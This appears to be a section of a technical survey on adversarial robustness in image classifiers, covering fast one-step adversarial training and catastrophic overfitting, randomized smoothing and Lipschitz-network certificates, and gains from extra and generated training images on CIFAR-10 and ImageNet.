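Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack began from a non-zero perturbation. They went back to FGSM, which had failed in 2016 and 2017, and started it from a random point in the ball. Their attack takes one step of 1.25ε (10/255 at ε = 8/255) along the sign of the gradient and clips the result. Because the attack has only one step, each update takes two passes.

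They also borrowed two techniques from a competition to speed up ordinary training. One steadily raises the learning rate and then lowers it, which reduces the number of epochs needed. The other does much of the arithmetic in half precision. The table shows how long each method took to reach about 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, on one RTX 2080 Ti. The first two rows use wide residual networks, and the last three use the smaller ResNet-18.

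| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, 2017 code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, 2019 code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, 7 steps, accelerated | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, accelerated | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start, accelerated | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

The last three rows fit the k + 1 rule almost exactly. Free training makes one pass per update, the one-step method makes two, and seven-step PGD makes eight. In each case, a pass over the data takes about 13 seconds.

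Most of the reduction in training time from 83 hours to six minutes came from the smaller network and the general techniques, which made PGD training 284 times faster. Replacing PGD's seven steps with one made training a further 2.8 times faster.

Wong and colleagues concluded that their one-step method was as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy was similar to the 45.8% reported for PGD training in 2017. But when they gave PGD training the same accelerations and 40 epochs, it reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. The gap was smaller on MNIST, where they trained two small networks at ε = 0.3. An exact verifier proved 96.7% of digits robust at ε = 0.1 for the network trained with 40-step PGD and 96.8% for the one trained with a single step. At ε = 0.3 the verification problem was too large to solve.

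The faster methods look worse under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists AutoAttack accuracies of 41.47% for free training, 43.21% for the one-step method and 44.04% for the 2017 recipe. Free training and the 2017 recipe use the same wide network, so their scores are directly comparable. Free training is 2.6 points behind, although it was ahead under PGD. The one-step method uses the smaller ResNet-18, which probably lowers its score. The 2017 score is also low for multi-step training, since the same basic method scores 53.42% with early stopping and a wider network.

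### Catastrophic overfitting

The one-step method is sensitive to its settings. When the attack started at the original image, or used a step of 16/255, the trained network had over 85% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under PGD. Wong and colleagues found that such networks became fairly robust early in training, then lost all robustness within a couple of epochs. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it destroys robustness to PGD on the training images too.

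Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also compared the direction of the input gradient at each image with its direction at a random point within ε of that image. The average similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the two directions were then almost unrelated.

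A toy loss shows how this misleads a one-step attack. The variable t is the fraction of the full step taken, from 0 to 1. Early in training the loss might be 0.4 + 0.6t, which is highest at t = 1, where FGSM lands. After the collapse it might be 0.1 + 8t(1 − t). The gradient at t = 0 still points forward, but the loss peaks at 2.1 halfway along and falls back to 0.1 at t = 1. FGSM therefore skips the peak and returns an image whose loss is no higher than the original's. PGD, with steps of a quarter of the distance, stops at the peak. Training on FGSM images leaves out the images near the peak, so it does nothing to flatten it. It has in effect become ordinary training, which is consistent with the rise in clean accuracy.

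Real collapsed networks have humps of this kind. Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with single steps of other sizes. Its accuracy stayed high under a step of 6/255 but fell sharply under a step of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist steps of one size instead of all perturbations in the ball.

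Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a similar filter in deep networks.

### GradAlign and stronger noise

Wong and colleagues thought a random start prevents the collapse by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every pixel change forced to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

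They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random point changes the image by about the same Euclidean distance as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as the random start, with robust accuracy of 45.4% against 45.6%. The random start raised the largest radius at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

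Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ), with η a random point in the ball.

The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction, as they do if the loss is linear. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255. But minimising it requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

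*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, a remedy that needs less computation. It adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, then takes a full FGSM step from there. It does not clip the result back into the ε-ball, so the direction of the step always affects the result. If ε is 8/255 and noise moves a pixel from 100/255 to 116/255, the step takes it to 124/255 or 108/255, depending on the gradient. Clipping would put it at 108/255 in both cases.

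N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness in a third of the computing time. Its perturbations are longer on average than those from a random start, so perturbation length cannot fully explain the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed smooth, as it does with GradAlign, and suggested that strong noise has a similar effect without an explicit penalty.

Other remedies alter the loss that the network minimises. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replaced the cross-entropy on the attacked image with

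L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²,

where z and z′ are the network's scores for the original and the attacked image. This is never smaller than the cross-entropy it replaces, and it penalises any large change in the scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 on the original and 1 and 0 on the attacked image, the cross-entropy is 0.31 and the bound is 0.50. Adding this loss to existing fast methods made them more robust. It bounds the loss only at the perturbation that the attack found, so it does not certify anything about the rest of the ball.

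### The FastAT Benchmark (April 2026)

By 2026 there were dozens of fast methods, but their inventors had tested them on different networks and with different training schedules. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each three times on CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18, 100 epochs and no extra images. Each run kept the version of the network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. Even plain FGSM training gets a respectable score this way, because the version kept is from before any collapse.

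| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Unaltered | AutoAttack (± spread between runs) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 |
| One step from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| LIET (2025) | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT (2021) | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
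| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

LIET is designed to keep information about the correct label out of the perturbations. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images, measured across a whole batch. Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights during training as the finished network.

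Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the result depends on whether PGD also averages its weights, as the one-step methods do. They beat PGD without averaging by up to six points. On CIFAR-10, none beats PGD with averaging, which is the fairer comparison, but the best come within half a point in about 40% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD with averaging 19.77%, and LIET again took about 40% of the time.

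Reliability is a bigger problem than average accuracy. Training with a random start has a spread of more than five points between runs at a perturbation size of 8/255, which is close to the largest it can handle. A 2024 method that encourages a linear loss averaged 32.46% with a spread of 25 points, so at least one run had probably collapsed. NuAT, the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaging reached 26.90%.

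### Rival explanations of the collapse (2026)

Researchers agree that the loss surface bends but disagree about why. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for the images responsible. They sorted each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. The most confident group tolerated this. Doubling the radius for the least confident group, mostly images the network already misclassified, made a collapse much more likely. When they halved the radius for the least confident 1/32 of each batch, clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. This agrees with the evidence that full-strength attacks on borderline images do more harm than good.

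Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also wrote *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants by adding a fixed pattern, or trigger, to some of the training images. In their account, one-step perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network develops a separate pathway that predicts the label from this pattern. This explains why a collapsed network can classify FGSM images as well as unaltered ones, or better, and still fail under PGD, because PGD perturbations lack the pattern. The idea is similar to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016.

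Remedies for backdoors had mixed results. Retraining a collapsed network on unaltered images restored some robustness, but the network soon collapsed again. Penalizing weights far from their layer's average kept training stable. This result is consistent with a separate pathway built from a few unusual weights, though the penalty might also help for other reasons.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied how the weights change during this collapse. Pan repeated plain FGSM training and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these saves, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% under PGD throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed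 ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by about 70%. Because the loss changes so little, its gradient barely pushes the weights back.

The drift and backdoor accounts may both be right, since one describes the path of the weights and the other describes what the network does at the end of it, but they lead to different remedies. Pan trains with one-step attacks and penalties that keep the outputs on original and attacked images close together, and resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.45%, almost the same as the 50.49% for PGD with weight averaging. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for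 PGD training. On CIFAR-100 the method scored 27.15%, slightly higher than PGD with averaging.

Resetting works only if the average is still sound. In plain FGSM training the average eventually drifts as well, and resetting does not save the network, even though Pan had measured the drift in this kind of training. A reset can also come too late. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and ended at 7.94%.

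A signal that takes less computation could give earlier warning than a check once per epoch. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that the attack uses with the gradient at the attacked image, which the weight update produces with almost no extra computation. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before a gap became visible between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under FGSM. Their method shortens the attack steps when the gradients diverge.

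Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence that a method is safe. Even if 53% of runs collapsed, four in a row would succeed about one time in twenty.

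## Certificates from random noise and from bounded sensitivity (2019 to 2026)

Faster attacks reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but they do not make the trained network easier to prove robust. Most proofs described so far compute bounds on every unit, layer by layer, and these bounds loosen as the network grows. Two other kinds of certificate avoid that calculation. Randomized smoothing counts how often a network predicts the same class on noisy copies of an image. Lipschitz networks are built from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, so their scores on the unaltered image are enough for a proof.

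### A majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that the base classifier gives most often. If that class has a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than

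R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives R = 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier. If 90% of the noisy copies of the original image are classified correctly, the worst case is that all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations away in the direction of the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary moves all its noisy copies with it, and the share classified correctly falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.25, the share is 68% at r = 0.2 and 50% at r = 0.32. Every other base classifier that starts at 90% does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on the network's layers or size, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier.

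Nobody can compute the exact share for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on its share, which serves as p. If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies receive that class, the true share is at least 90.0% with 99.9% confidence. The program abstains if the lower bound is not above one half. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, with up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so up to about ten false certificates are expected in a test set of 10,000 images.

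Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.8σ. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network took 15 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, or about 42 hours for the test set. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, though the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

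An ordinarily trained network classifies images with this much noise poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave 75% clean accuracy and 43% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but could not certify any images at a radius of 1.0. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 47%, and certified accuracy was 34% at a radius of 0.5 and 22% at 1.0.

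### What an ℓ2 radius is worth in ℓ∞

These radii measure the ℓ2, or Euclidean, length of the whole change. A radius of 0.32 lets an attacker change one colour value by about 82/255, or 100 values by 8/255 each, but all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by only 1.5/255. If every value changes by ε, the length is

ε√3072 ≈ 55.4ε.

An ℓ2 certificate therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 only if R is at least 0.435, and the ball of radius 8/255 only if R is at least 1.74. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.74 requires the classifier to give the same answer on 99.97% of noisy copies. With σ = 1.0, 96% is enough, but at that noise level the classifier misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images.

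A better conversion would not help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares fails. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value changes by the full ε, is such a change once its length, 55.4ε, exceeds R. Other kinds of noise have a similar limit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, cite several proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates when ε is larger than the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values.

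### Training against attacks on the vote

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, kept this certificate and changed how the base network learns. They ran PGD against the smoothed classifier during training. For an image x with label y, the attack looks for an image x′ within a chosen ℓ2 distance that maximises

−log [ average of F(x′ + noise) over m noisy copies ],

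where F is the probability that the base network gives the correct class. Each step averages the probabilities over up to eight copies, takes the gradient of the loss on that average, and moves the image. The training step then uses the attacked image with the same noise added.

It matters whether the attack averages before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose there are two classes and three noisy copies. Perturbation P lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.4 on every copy. Perturbation Q leaves it at 0.99 on two copies and lowers it to 0.01 on the third. P makes all three copies vote for the wrong class, while Q changes only one vote. If the attack averages the three losses, Q has a loss of 1.54 and P only 0.92, so the attack picks Q and the majority vote stays correct. If it averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, P has a loss of 0.92 and Q only 0.41, so it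 picks P. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses and found the attack ineffective.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best network for each radius. The second column converts the ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞. The last column gives the accuracy with self-training on unlabelled images.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius covered | Trained on noise | Noise and attacks | Noise, attacks and 500,000 extra images |
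|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| 1.75 | 8.05/255 | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| 2.25 | 10.4/255 | 4% | 16% | 17% |

Attack training added 12 to 16 percentage points of certified accuracy at every radius in the table. Sometimes it lowered clean accuracy only slightly. At σ = 0.25, one attack-trained network had 74% clean accuracy, compared with 75% for noise training alone, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 was 47% instead of 27%. A few settings produced a network that did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%.

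Adversarial training directly raises this certificate because the certificate depends only on the vote. In an ordinary network, PGD training may make an image robust while the bounds on the network's units stay too loose to prove it. With smoothing, a higher share of correct votes always means a larger certified radius, however complicated the network. The votes also became more decisive, and among the networks chosen for a radius of 1.0, the share of images on which the certification program abstained fell from 29.5% to 5.8%. A weak attack during training leads only to smaller radii, never to a false certificate.

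The attack used in training must still target the vote, not the base network. When Salman and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD on the base network, with or without added noise, they certified fewer images at every radius than with their own method. Their method's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy that the noise-trained networks kept under attack, so its gain cannot be an artefact of easier proofs. No future attack can reverse that ranking unless some of the certificates are false, which has a small chance of happening.

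After conversion to ℓ∞, their best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 50.0% and 70.2% for the 2018 IBP network. The 68.2% is also higher than the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues reported in 2026 for their best ReLU network, although their proofs are deterministic and the proofs behind the 68.2% are probabilistic. The conversion loses too much at 8/255, where the 25% in the table is well below the 32% to 33% certified with CROWN-IBP in 2019.

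### Networks that cannot amplify a change

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that smoothing makes Φ⁻¹(p) such a function, with L = 1/σ for ℓ2 distance. With σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(p) falls by at most 4 per unit of distance, so a value of 1.28 stays positive within a distance of 0.32, the same as the certified radius.

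A network can also have this property by construction. If no layer amplifies a change in its input, the whole network does not either, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Its logit margin on the unaltered image then gives a certified radius, but the rule for converting margin to radius depends on the distance metric.

- In ℓ∞, a change of at most ε per pixel moves each score by at most ε. The correct score can fall by ε while another rises by ε, so the radius is half the margin. A margin of 0.08 gives 0.04, which covers 8/255.
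- In ℓ2, the scores together move no further than the image does. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 times that distance, so the radius is the margin divided by √2. A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35.

The certificate takes one forward pass and no sampling. Training does not need attacks, because a loss that penalizes small margins on the original image also protects nearby images.

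Every ordinary feed-forward network also has a Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constants of its layers usually gives a bound far too large to use, as Szegedy and colleagues found with AlexNet. Without a usable bound, a large margin does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's margin was 10.2, yet a change of ℓ2 length 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

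### SortNet for ℓ∞

The usual way to make a layer 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ is to keep the absolute weights of each unit from adding up to more than 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that networks of weighted sums restricted in this way fail on very simple tasks. One such task is to decide whether an image of d pixels, each black (0) or white (1), contains any white pixel. A unit with equal weights can give each pixel a weight of only 1/d. One white pixel then raises the score by 1/d, and an attacker can move the score halfway back by changing every pixel by 1/(2d), which limits the certified radius to 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The maximum of the pixels is also a 1-Lipschitz function, and it would answer the same question with a radius of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that extra layers and other activation functions do not help as long as each layer computes weighted sums and then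 applies a function to each unit separately.

The remedy is to use units that compare their inputs. An earlier design by some of the same researchers, the ℓ∞-distance network, uses units that measure the largest difference between any input and a stored value. SortNet generalises this by sorting values from largest to smallest and giving them weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ at each place. With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, as in the earlier design. Sorting thousands of values for every unit would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues derived a random estimate that has the right average and needs no explicit sorting. Training then takes about as much computation as ordinary training. On a variant of ImageNet, SortNet beat the best earlier result with 1/22 of the training time.

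Melis and colleagues compare it with other certified networks in ℓ∞. The IBP figures come from a later benchmark and are higher than the 2018 figures at most of these radii.

| Images | ε | SortNet, unaltered | SortNet, proved | IBP, unaltered | IBP, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.01% | 98.14% | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.46% | 93.40% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
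| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

SortNet's advantage is almost entirely at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where its certified accuracy of 40.39% was still ahead of the 35.84% reached by the best ReLU network in the 2026 comparison. It is also close to the 2017 PGD network's 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which a better attack could still lower. However, SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%, compared with 87.14% for the 2017 network.

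### LipNeXt for ℓ2

In ℓ2, the natural building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input and so preserves its length. Earlier networks computed these matrices from unrestricted weights at every step, which was slow and kept the networks small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, which the method approximates with a few terms of a series. Once per epoch, it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

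Image networks must also combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture, so LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. The non-linear step takes the absolute value of some channels, which cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

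The table gives CIFAR-10 results. BRONet is the strongest earlier Lipschitz network overall in the comparison. The radii are ℓ2 lengths, although they are conventionally written over 255, as pixel limits are. An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.95/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered | Proved, 36/255 | Proved, 72/255 | Proved, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
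| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training images from a generative model helped more than the new design. They added 11.6 points to the smaller LipNeXt's certified accuracy at the largest radius, where its lead over BRONet is less than one point. Without generated images, a further increase in LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues, drawing in part on a 2024 study by Altstidl and colleagues, report that the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks rises steadily with the number of generated images. They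 also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

LipNeXt kept improving on ImageNet as it grew to two billion parameters. It reached 22.4% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier Lipschitz network. In 2019, smoothing with adversarial training had already certified 45% of a 500-image sample at that radius, with 55% clean accuracy. LipNeXt's advantage over smoothing is that its certificate is deterministic and needs only one pass through the network, while smoothing needs 100,000 passes for a probabilistic certificate.

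A deterministic certificate can still be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one Lipschitz certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on too many digits for that figure to be correct. A common method of estimating how much a layer amplifies its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that estimate, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic, and rounding errors can leave its matrices not quite orthogonal.

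## More data and larger networks (2019 to 2026)

Extra training images improved LipNeXt more than its new design did, and they have also driven much of the progress in adversarial training. The table shows the main advances on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the networks are wide residual networks, and the second column gives each network's number of layers and width factor.

| Step | Layers, width | Extra images | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
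|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, 2017 | 34, 10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 34, 10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Unlabelled photographs, 2019 | 28, 10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network and tuned recipe, 2020 | 70, 16 | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| Generated images, 2021 | 70, 16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Better diffusion model, 2023 | 70, 16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
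| More generated images, 2024 | 94, 16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first nine points came largely from early stopping, since Rice and colleagues got about the same result by adding it to the 2017 recipe. This gain needed neither more data nor a larger network.

### Unlabelled photographs

Schmidt and colleagues had argued that robust training needs many more examples than ordinary training. Labelled examples are expensive, but the stability term in TRADES does not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) therefore used unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

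Most pictures in that collection show something outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that were close to a test image. They then applied robust self-training to CIFAR-10 and these 500,000 pictures, using TRADES as the training method. The resulting network was 62.5% accurate under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES alone. AutoAttack later lowered the 62.5% to 59.53%.

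An experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, tested how much true labels matter when adding training images. Training on 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with model-generated labels raised accuracy to 86.0%, and using the true labels for those images raised it only to 86.4%.

The Gaussian task from the sample-size theory shows why wrong labels do so little harm. If the computed labels are right two thirds of the time, each wrong label cancels a right one when the learner averages its examples, and a third of the true difference between the classes remains. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the average still points in the right direction.

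On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 true labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images gave more robustness than training with all 50,000 true labels alone. The gain shrank as more unlabelled images were added, and the first 100,000 gave about half the gain of all 500,000. Altering the existing images more strongly, such as by blanking out patches, added essentially no robustness.

The relevance of the added pictures also matters. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently used pictures from the same collection, and its best network trained on 200,000 of them because 500,000 made the result worse. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues selected pictures with a different classifier and measured robust accuracies of 57.29% with 200,000, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a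 million. The larger selections included lower-ranked pictures, which resembled CIFAR-10 less.

### Larger networks and tuned recipes

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which details mattered. Their baseline, a 28-layer network trained with PGD and early stopping, had a robust accuracy of 50.80% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41% with 500,000 added photographs. They measured robust accuracy with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

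| Single change to the baseline | Gain, CIFAR-10 alone | Gain, with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | 1.11 points | 1.04 points |
| Averaging the weights during training | 1.41 points | 0.73 points |
| A smooth activation function (SiLU) in place of max(0, z) | 0.8 points | 1.13 points |

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training with early stopping alone matches the gain from TRADES. Here both methods used early stopping and TRADES was still slightly ahead, which qualifies that finding.

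Some changes only appeared to help. When the training attack maximised the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy, accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 53.87% to 54.72%, but accuracy under the stronger attacks fell from 50.80% to 48.79%. The network had learned to mask its gradients, which made PGD less effective. Anyone who trains with a margin attack, as Robey and colleagues later proposed, has to check for gradient masking.

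Together, the successful changes raised the AutoAttack score of a 28-layer network trained with the extra photographs from 59.53% to 62.80%. A 70-layer network, with 267 million weights instead of 36 million, reached 65.88%. The changes and the larger network therefore added about three points each. Without the photographs, the larger network reached only 57.20%, so the extra data added more than either.

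### Generated images

A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added a million images generated this way and reached 64.25% with the 70-layer network, up from 57.20% without extra data. It also pasted patches of training images into one another, so the generated images may not account for the whole gain. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million generated images and reached 66.11%, slightly more than Gowal and colleagues had achieved with photographs. With that many images, even a ResNet-18 reached 58.63%, more than the 70-layer network without extra data.

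These generators were trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, and RobustBench lists the resulting networks as using no extra data. Surprisingly, the generated images still help, probably because they prevent robust overfitting. A large network cannot memorise 100 million attacked images as easily as 50,000, and because the generated images fall between and around the originals, the network has to learn stable predictions in those regions too.

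In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained the same transformer on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images.

| Share of generated images | Unaltered | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
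| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The transformer did almost as well without any real images as with the best mixture. Trained on real images alone, it was poor even at ordinary classification, which fits the explanation that it had too few images to learn from.

The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used half as many images as the best 2021 network, but from a newer generator. With a network of the same size, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points and clean accuracy by 4.5. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero when those statistics match.

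In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used three good generators, the best with an FID of 1.65, to make 300 million different images. Their largest network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71%, the top score on RobustBench. The three-point gain over 2023 cannot be credited to the images alone, because the network's size, data and training length all changed at once.

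1-Lipschitz networks also benefit from generated images, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that the gains eventually faded unless the network grew too.

### The top of the leaderboard

The top network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, 1.1 points less than RobustBench's ordinary network at 94.78%. In 2017 the difference was almost eight points. A network can therefore be considerably robust and still reach an accuracy on unaltered images that would once have been respectable for an ordinary network.

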